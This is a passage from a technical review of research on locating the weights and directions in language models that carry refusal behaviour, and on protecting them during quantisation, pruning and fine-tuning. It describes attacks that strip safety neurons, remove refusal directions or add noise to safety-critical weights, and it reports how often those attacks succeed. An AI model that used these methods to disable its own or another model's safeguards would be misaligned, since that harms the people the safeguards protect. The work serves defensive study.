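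Accuracy tests can miss the damage. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than the other models after 4-bit quantisation, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8%. Refusal tests can also miss damage. According to *QuantiBias* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98% of directly harmful requests when stored with about one bit per weight, but its open-ended answers had already become more biased under milder quantisation.

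Quantisation can also undo unlearning. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had tried to remove. It argues that standard methods fail because they minimise the error in reproducing the original model's numbers, which does not specifically protect alignment. Weighting that error by Fisher information would give more weight to rounding errors that affect the outputs on safety data, although it would still give too little weight to confident refusals.

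Some systems also quantise the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results while a model processes and generates text. Fisher values for the weights don't cover this form of compression. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusals collapsed at 6 bits in a Qwen model but only at 2 bits in Llama and Gemma models, so each model should be tested separately.

### Spreading refusals over more of the network

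Protecting the right weights is easier if refusals depend on only a few of them, but so is attacking them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use pruning during training to reduce this dependence. Their method, ABS-Align, works as follows:

1. Run pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, through the model and find the neurons whose activations differ most. Mark the top 1% in each layer as safety neurons, switch them off, and search again, for five rounds in all.
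2. Freeze the marked neurons and switch off the highest-scoring ones.
3. Train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, with some ordinary instructions mixed in.
4. Switch off the next group of marked neurons at regular intervals, until all of them are off.
5. Restore all the marked neurons after training.

The model has to learn to refuse without its original safety neurons, and gets them back at the end. The researchers then attacked the models in three ways: by searching for safety neurons again and removing them, by removing the refusal direction from the activations, and by rewriting harmful prompts in ten styles. The table's columns for the first two attacks give the average harmfulness of the answers, from 0 to 1. The first column uses the worst answer to each prompt over five rounds of removal. The columns after these two give percentages. Each cell gives the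 result before and after ABS-Align.

| Model | Neurons removed | Direction removed | Rewritten prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42 → 13 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48 → 18 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53 → 33 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69 → 27 | 3 → 1 |

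All three attacks became much less effective. Extending the neuron search from five rounds to fifteen raised the first score to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below the original models. The low refusal rates on harmless prompts may be slightly lower than they would be on prompts from elsewhere, because training used 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts. The researchers did not study attacks that fine-tune the model.

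Controls on Gemma show that the choice of neurons matters. Gradually switching off the safety neurons lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training without pruning lowered it to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra safety training, but more comes from gradually removing the selected neurons.

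ABS-Align selects neurons by their activations, so it doesn't test Fisher scores directly, but it shows that training can change which parts of a model refusals depend on. A developer who locates safety parameters once and protects only those, through EWC, a frozen mask or a pruning rule, may miss parameters that become important later. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cause this change deliberately, and ordinary fine-tuning may cause much less of it. Measuring again after each stage of training would reveal any change.

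Spreading refusals out also makes individual importance scores less informative. As in the example with a and b, each weight can seem unimportant because others would compensate for its removal, even if removing them all would end the refusals. These backups might help models trained with ABS-Align retain their refusals after ordinary pruning, but the experiments tested only deliberate attacks.

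## Testing whether the selected parameters carry aligned behaviour

EWC, unlearning and pruning all depend on a ranking of parameters, but a good or bad result from one of these methods gives little evidence of whether the ranking is right. EWC's weak result on mathematics data, for instance, could come from a poor ranking or from a badly chosen penalty strength. A direct test is to change only the selected parameters and check whether safe behaviour degrades more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere in the model.

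### What a convincing test needs

Suppose that removing the top-ranked 1% of weights raises the attack success rate from 10% to 50%. Removing a random 1% might do the same, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from refusing. Only a random control can rule this out. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusals in a vision-language model. In a copy of the model pruned by 50%, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% with these components switched off and 32.6% with random components switched off instead.

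A purely random control can be too easy to beat. SNIP and the Fisher pruning score both take weight size into account, so they tend to select large weights, and removing a large weight usually disturbs a network more than removing a small one. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore matched their random control by size in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They sorted the selected weights in each matrix into 20 size groups and drew the same number of unselected weights from each group. For a Fisher ranking, a stricter control would use weights with equally high Fisher values on ordinary text. If removing those weights weakens refusals just as much, the ranking only identifies weights that matter for everything the model does.

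Removing the selected weights and removing random ones should also do equal damage to general ability. Suppose removing the selected 1% of weights raises the ASR by 40 points and lowers a capability score by 15, while removing a random 1% changes the two by only 1 point and half a point. The selected weights look 40 times as important for safety, but they are also 30 times as important for capability. A fairer comparison removes more random weights until capability has also fallen by 15 points. If the ASR has risen by 35 points by then, the ranking adds very little. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the drop in refusals that Dhoka and colleagues saw after removing whole layers was specific to safety or part of the collapse of the model's other abilities.

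A test should count refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text separately, because a damaged model may produce gibberish, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker either. Automatic counts also need checking by hand. Dhoka and colleagues' phrase-matching classifier agreed with hand labels on 92% of 240 answers but missed about one refusal in eight.

The test prompts should come from a different collection than the prompts used for ranking, because the selected weights might otherwise be specific to the topics and phrasing of one collection. Repeating the test with several random seeds shows whether the result depends on a particular sample of prompts or noise. For Fisher rankings, researchers should also repeat the test with several estimators, since the choice between sampled and dataset labels can change which parameters rank highest, and so can batching.

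Even a ranking that passes all these checks may not help to protect a model, because removing weights shows only that the behaviour depends on them now. Fine-tuning can still end refusals by changing weights that no one selected. The last check is to freeze the selected weights, fine-tune the rest, and compare the result with that of freezing the same number of random weights. For a fair comparison, both models should learn the new task equally well, because a model that learns less usually forgets less too.

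### Separating safety scores from utility scores

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every weight in Llama-2 chat models two SNIP scores, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for answers to ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions, a method called set-difference selection. For example, if weights a, b and c rank highest for refusals and b, c and d rank highest for ordinary instructions, only a is selected.

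The second ranking was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the top weights by safety score alone, refusals disappeared, but average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Three of the tasks have two possible answers and three have four, so guessing gives about 0.375.

With set difference, removing less than 3% of the weights pushed the ASR close to 100%, both in normal use and under attack, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues describe the model's utility as mostly intact, which slightly overstates the result. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 loses about 40% of the model's accuracy above chance, so general damage may explain some of the missing refusals. A second version of the method, which removes directions from the weight matrices instead of individual weights, gave a cleaner result. In one case accuracy stayed at 0.58,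 while the ASR reached 71% in normal use and 97% with adversarial text. This is good evidence that an edit can damage refusals without causing general damage.

The experiments also have weaknesses, since the prompts for ranking and testing both came from AdvBench and the ASR is the crude phrase count described earlier. Set difference also depends on the choice of cut-offs. If a weight ranks just below the cut-off for general use, the method treats it as specific to safety, although it may matter a good deal for both.

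Wei and colleagues compared their selection method with probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from a component's activations. For more than half of the attention heads, the classifier was over 95% accurate. But at the same level of general accuracy, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusals less than removing the weights selected by set difference. A component can therefore contain information about harmfulness without being important for refusing.

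Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few ordinary instructions while freezing the top safety weights, but this did little to preserve the model's safety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

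Freezing helped somewhat after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 50 or 100, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The benefit after 10 examples may reflect slower learning, since the table doesn't include a model with random weights frozen or show how well each model learned the new instructions.

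Other studies have had more success with freezing. In the experiments with rewritten weight matrices described earlier, Kim and colleagues found a clear benefit from freezing only 10% of the parameters. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, by Li and colleagues, cites two more studies in which freezing a safety region preserved refusals. These experiments differed in their training data, how they selected weights and how many they froze, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

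### Adding noise to the highest-scoring weights

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* introduces a score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI) and compares it with several others. A weight's ESI is the rate at which a safety rating of the model's own answers changes with that weight, multiplied by the standard deviation of the weights, which is used as a guess at how far the weight is likely to move. A judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rates the answers, and a smooth approximation of the generated tokens lets gradients pass from the judge back into the model.

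The researchers ranked the weights using AdvBench prompts, added random noise to the top 1%, and tested the models on HarmBench. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the harmful request, counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Model | No noise | Random | Gradient magnitude | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
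| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

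Random noise had almost no effect. Disturbing the weights selected by any of the three scores had a larger effect, although the advantage of the two ordinary gradient scores varied greatly between models. On the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which had no explicit safety training, those two did little better than chance. One likely reason is that they measure the loss on a supplied refusal, which reveals little about a model that seldom refuses. Disturbing the weights selected by ESI, which rates the model's actual answers, still had a large effect.

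An ASR near 35% measured on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of prompts alone. The 5-point gap between gradient magnitude and SNIP on Llama3-8B is therefore less certain than their lead over random noise. The paper doesn't report results for repeated draws of noise, and some of its figures suggest that the ASR would vary between draws. For example, on a second benchmark, WildJailbreak, adding random noise to 0.1% of Llama3-70B's weights appeared to lower the ASR from 34.2% to 31.5%.

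The comparison leaves out the diagonal Fisher, and gradient magnitude is not a reliable substitute because the two can rank weights in opposite orders. The paper defines gradient magnitude as the absolute value of the accumulated gradient, so gradients of opposite sign cancel, whereas the Fisher squares each gradient before averaging. For example, a weight with gradients of 3 and −3 on two prompts has a gradient magnitude of 0 and a Fisher value of 9, while a weight with gradients of 1 and 1 scores 1 on both measures.

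Gradient magnitude does rank parameters exactly as the batched empirical Fisher does when the whole dataset is a single batch, so the results in the table apply to code that takes this shortcut. SNIP is a better guide to the Fisher pruning score because it takes absolute values separately for each prompt, so values from different prompts don't cancel. A properly computed diagonal Fisher could do better or worse than either gradient magnitude or SNIP, particularly since confident refusals would contribute so little to it.

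The study also didn't match the damage to general ability between noise on the top 1% of weights and noise on a random 1%, and it reports no capability tests for the models with added noise. Under the strict rating, an incoherent answer can't fully comply with a request, so these models clearly kept enough ability to give harmful answers. But weights that matter for refusals may also matter for mathematics or for following instructions, so noise on the top 1% probably did far more general damage.

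It is also unclear why the ASR rose so consistently. ESI is a first-order estimate, and to first order, random noise should make a model safer as often as it makes it less safe, because each weight is as likely to go up as down. A model that refuses nearly everything has little room to get safer, which could explain most rows of the table. But the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 55% of harmful prompts, and its ASR still rose by 23 points. The cause may be curvature, which ESI ignores, or broader damage to the model. A capability test would help to distinguish the two.

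The paper's freezing experiment comes closer to meeting the requirements above. The researchers fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems, training either a random 10% of the weights or the 10% with the lowest ESI scores. Each cell gives mathematics accuracy followed by HarmBench ASR, as percentages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random 10% trained | Lowest-scoring 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
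| Llama3-8B | 71.1 / 15.0 | 77.8 / 26.1 | 78.0 / 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 / 32.0 | 79.5 / 43.4 | 79.8 / 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5 / 13.0 | 80.9 / 23.7 | 81.3 / 13.1 |

The models learned equally well, but only those whose trained weights were chosen at random became less safe. Results for news classification and medical questions were similar. Slower learning can't explain this difference, so the scores help identify which weights developers can safely train.

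However, the paper describes its method as freezing the safety-critical weights, while this experiment froze 90% of all weights. The result shows that the lowest-scoring weights are safe to change, but not that refusals would survive if only the top 1% stayed fixed. Wei and colleagues froze at most 67% and saw refusals collapse. The safest weights to train may also be the least sensitive on any text. Training the 10% of weights that score lowest on ordinary instructions would test this.

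A third experiment trained only the highest-scoring 1% of the base Llama3-8B's weights, using examples of refusals. This lowered the ASR from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training every weight lowered it to 4.0%, and training a random 1% lowered it to 32.7%. Training the high-scoring weights is evidently an effective way to teach a model to refuse, but an aligned model's existing refusals may still depend on other weights.

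### Directions taken from alignment updates

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested directions instead of individual weights. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change in each weight matrix. If these directions encode safety, a developer could use them to filter later updates, removing the harmful part and keeping the rest. They tried this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

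Ponkshe and colleagues first fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading alignment directions. As a control, they kept the part in the same number of random directions. Measured by squared length, the leading directions contained no more of the harmful update than of the useful one. But updates along the leading directions did more than updates along random ones to make the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful. They conclude that these are directions of "general parameter sensitivity".

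They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Each cell in the table gives mathematics accuracy in per cent, followed by a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Leading half kept | Random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 60 / 2.16 | 55 / 1.80 | 52 / 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 73 / 1.99 | 65 / 1.69 | 64 / 1.57 |
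| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 1.96 | 75 / 1.60 | 75 / 1.48 |

For the smallest model, the leading half preserved more of both the mathematics and the harm. For the 7B model, it preserved more of the harm but no more of the mathematics. This may suggest a weak link with safety in particular, though a difference of 0.12 on a five-point scale could easily be noise.

Ponkshe and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which is closer to what a defence would do. They removed the leading directions from the mixed update, and harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced mathematics accuracy faster but harmfulness at a similar rate, so it reduced usefulness more without an extra gain in safety. The conclusion was the same when they treated each layer separately or used a model trained for safety in a different way.

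They then compared the main directions of the updates themselves, and the harmful and useful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both would move the model within that subspace, in opposite directions. When they repeated this with models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

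These results apply only partly to Fisher information. A weight difference measures how far training moved a parameter, while Fisher information measures how sensitive the outputs are to moving it. For example, if alignment moved one parameter by 1 and another by 0.05, and their Fisher values are 0.001 and 4, the quadratic rule gives KL divergences of 0.0005 and 0.005. Ranking by weight difference would put the first parameter above the second, although moving the second had ten times the effect on the outputs.

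SafeAnchor's subspaces are also much smaller. Ponkshe and colleagues' smallest subspaces cover about 1% of the dimensions of each weight matrix, while SafeAnchor removes about eight Fisher directions per layer, or 0.006%. SafeAnchor kept most of the models' safety and reduced learning only modestly, which is better than the proportional trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues found. This may be partly because SafeAnchor's new data was harmless. Preventing accidental damage to refusals is easier than separating harmful lessons from useful ones in the same update.

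Their general point still applies to a Fisher ranking computed from safety data alone. Directions of general sensitivity should rank first, because a small change along them alters almost any output.

### Beating chance without being specific

These findings are consistent if most of the weights that matter for safety also matter for other things. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights. Removing any one of 100 shared weights does 10 units of damage to safety and 10 to general ability. Removing any one of 10 safety-specific weights does 5 units of damage to safety and none to general ability. Removing any one of the other weights does 0.01 units of damage to both.

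A ranking on safety data puts the 100 shared weights at the top. Removing them does 1,000 units of damage to safety, almost 90 times the damage from removing a random 100 (about 11 units), yet none of them is specific to safety. Set difference works better, because taking the top 110 weights for safety and discarding the top 100 for general ability leaves exactly the 10 specific ones.

Wei and colleagues saw both parts of this pattern. Removing the weights that scored highest for safety also damaged the model's general ability, while removing the weights found by set difference did much less general damage. In the noise experiments, gradient scores usually beat chance, but without capability tests we can't tell how many of the selected weights were shared. Ponkshe and colleagues' directions behave mostly like the 100 shared weights.

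### Scores that keep the sign

Fisher information can't distinguish a weight that supports a behaviour from one that suppresses it, because squaring a gradient discards its sign. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign. They looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers once an attack has got past its refusals. For each weight w they computed

score = average of w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about minus this amount. A negative score therefore means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have gradients of −2 and 2. Both have a squared gradient of 4, so a Fisher ranking treats them alike, but removing the first makes harmful answers less likely and removing the second makes them more likely.

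The researchers excluded selected weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and removed the rest from the models. The removed weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model. The researchers used AdvBench to select the weights and a separate dataset to test the models, with three random seeds and about 17 tests of general ability. A classifier rated answers from 0 to 1 by how willing and how useful they were, so gibberish scored low. The table shows ratings before and after the removal, both for a model fine-tuned on harmless instructions and for a prompt containing 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers.

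| Model | After harmless fine-tuning | With 256 invented exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.425 → 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.286 → 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 → 0.153 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Neither a random set of weights of the same size nor the next weights in the ranking had the same effect. General ability was mostly preserved, and instruction following declined the most. This is the most thorough of these tests, and it shows that a ranking can find weights fairly specific to a safety-related behaviour.

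The weights weren't perfectly specific, since the edited models also refused more harmless questions about finance. More refusals alone would lower the ratings, so the researchers also disabled the models' refusals. Harmful answers remained rare, and the models often produced incoherent text instead. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge was still in the models.

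Further results suggest that this separation comes from the model's training as well as from the method. Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove factual knowledge in the same way without damaging other abilities. Harmful answers were also easier to separate in aligned models than in their base versions. In a series of OLMo checkpoints, the separation appeared gradually and became stronger once training taught the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. A Fisher ranking that finds nothing specific in a base model might therefore do better on its aligned version.

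Losing the sign can matter in practice. *Imprint Reader* (2026) tried to find weights in Qwen3-14B whose removal would make refusals either more or less common. Its own method raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1% when the target was more refusals, and lowered it to 55.4% when the target was fewer. Most of the other methods tested, including set difference and Wanda, either gave similar results for both targets or hardly changed the refusal rate. The new method's effects were also small, especially when lowering refusals, so changing the refusal rate in a chosen direction seems harder than just changing it.

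A developer who only wants to protect parameters can ignore the sign of a score, because EWC resists movement in both directions. Unlearning and pruning push each weight in a particular direction, so a signed score is a useful check on a Fisher ranking for those edits.

### Whether rankings stay the same

If a ranking reflects a real property of the model, it should select roughly the same components whichever safety dataset is used. Li and colleagues tested this by applying each method to ten datasets and calculating the intersection over union, which is the number of components selected every time divided by the number selected at least once. A value of 1 means that all ten selections are identical. The table gives the range of values over three or four models, before and after the researchers discarded components that were also important for ordinary instructions.

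| Method | All selected components | After set difference |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But the measure is strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it is selected with every dataset. If ten equally large selections have an intersection over union of 0.29, the weights common to all ten can make up between 31% and 80% of each selection, depending on how much the rest of the selections overlap. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically no weights in common. SNIP therefore selects a substantial share of the same weights with every dataset, though it isn't clear how large that share is.

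The drop after set difference is more worrying because it means that the weights selected most consistently across datasets are largely ones that also serve general ability, while the selection of weights that seem specific to safety depends more on the dataset. This agrees with the imagined model above, in which shared weights dominate any ranking on safety data.

Subject matter explains some of the variation. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets on similar subjects gave more similar SNIP and Wanda selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Some of the selected weights probably help the model to understand the subject of a request. Nine of the ten datasets in the main test came from one source, so the selections may agree less on more varied data than the table suggests. For safety neurons, the overlap fell by 23.7% when the dataset from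 the other source was added last, compared with 3.3% when one of the nine was added last.

Li and colleagues didn't test Fisher rankings, which could be less stable than SNIP's because squaring the gradients gives more influence to a few prompts with very large ones. Averaging over more prompts would reduce this problem, and it would be fairly easy to run the same comparison with the diagonal Fisher.

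Two different selections can also have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues found that their refusal weights for Llama-3.1-8B overlapped by only 0.02% (intersection over union) with those selected by Wei and colleagues' method, yet removing either set reduced refusals. The low overlap may partly reflect a difference in size, because if one set is thousands of times larger than the other, their intersection over union will be tiny even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. But if the sets are separate, refusals depend on many parts that can each fail on their own, and protecting one set would leave the others exposed.

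Rankings may also change during training. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) tracked Fisher values while fine-tuning image models and used changes in their distribution to decide when to stop training each group of parameters. In one small model, the distribution changed 11 times as fast in the most active layers as in the most stable ones.

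This suggests that a safety ranking estimated before fine-tuning becomes outdated sooner in some layers than in others. However, Rostami and colleagues compared histograms of the Fisher values, not the order of the parameters. The ranking can change even when the histogram is stable, because two parameters that exchange Fisher values of 1 and 9 reverse their order but leave the histogram the same.

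### Behaviours other than refusal

Orgad and colleagues' results show why refusal is an incomplete measure of aligned behaviour. Removing the weights behind refusals left the ability to write harmful answers intact, and vice versa. Once the researchers stopped them from refusing to discuss a harmful request, models that could no longer write harmful answers could still recognise the request as harmful and explain what was wrong with it. Refusing harmful requests, answering them, recognising them and explaining their harm relied on largely separate weights. A developer who protects only the parameters behind refusals may therefore leave other safety-related abilities unprotected.

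They also applied their method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, and used the misaligned models' answers to score the weights of the original model. They then removed the selected weights from the original and fine-tuned it on the same bad advice. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice, but became misaligned on other subjects less often. Removing weights selected with one kind of advice often helped against another kind too. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not help.

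An answer counted as misaligned in this test only if it was coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. Incoherent answers would therefore also lower the count, but the edited models largely kept their general abilities, so incoherence is unlikely to explain the reduction. The models also still gave the bad advice, so they are unlikely to have simply failed to learn the narrow task. This is better evidence of specificity than most studies of refusal provide. The scores were again signed and used no Fisher information, so the result doesn't show whether a Fisher ranking would find the same weights. None of these studies ran a comparable test for honesty or the accuracy of medical advice.

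### How to test a Fisher ranking directly

No experiment in this section ranks weights by the diagonal Fisher. The closest direct evidence comes from the study of sensitive directions, where SafeAnchor preserved safety by removing Fisher directions and the overlap score partly predicted which datasets would do harm. Neither result shows how well Fisher values rank individual parameters, or whether those parameters are specific to safety.

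Noise is a good way to start, because it suits the diagonal approximation. If the noise in different weights is independent, the interactions between them cancel on average. The expected KL divergence for noise with standard deviation s is then about

½ s² Σ Fᵢ,

summed over the selected weights. This formula also gives a way to equalise general damage. Suppose a set of 1,000 weights has an average Fisher value of 0.02 on ordinary text. Noise of 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1. A second set of 1,000 weights with an average of 0.005 needs noise of 0.2 to give the same result. Researchers would still have to confirm with capability tests that the two models are equally damaged, because the quadratic rule fails for large changes.

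The most informative test would compare weights ranked by Fisher value on safety data, by Fisher value on ordinary text, and by the ratio of the two. If removing the top weights from the first two rankings weakens refusals equally at the same loss of capability, the safety data has added nothing. If the ratio ranking weakens refusals more at that loss, Fisher information can find weights that are specific to safety. Comparisons with SNIP and size-matched random weights would show whether estimating Fisher information is worth the extra work. The safety data should include borderline requests as well as blatant ones, so that researchers can check whether confident refusals count too little in the Fisher estimate.

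Freezing is a harder test for the diagonal Fisher, because fine-tuning moves many weights together and the interactions between them no longer cancel. Researchers could freeze the top 1%, 10% and 50% of each ranking, fine-tune on harmless data until every model reaches the same accuracy on the new task, and measure refusals on prompts from a new source. The intermediate levels would help explain why freezing 67% of the weights failed in Wei and colleagues' experiment while freezing 90% worked in the ESI study.
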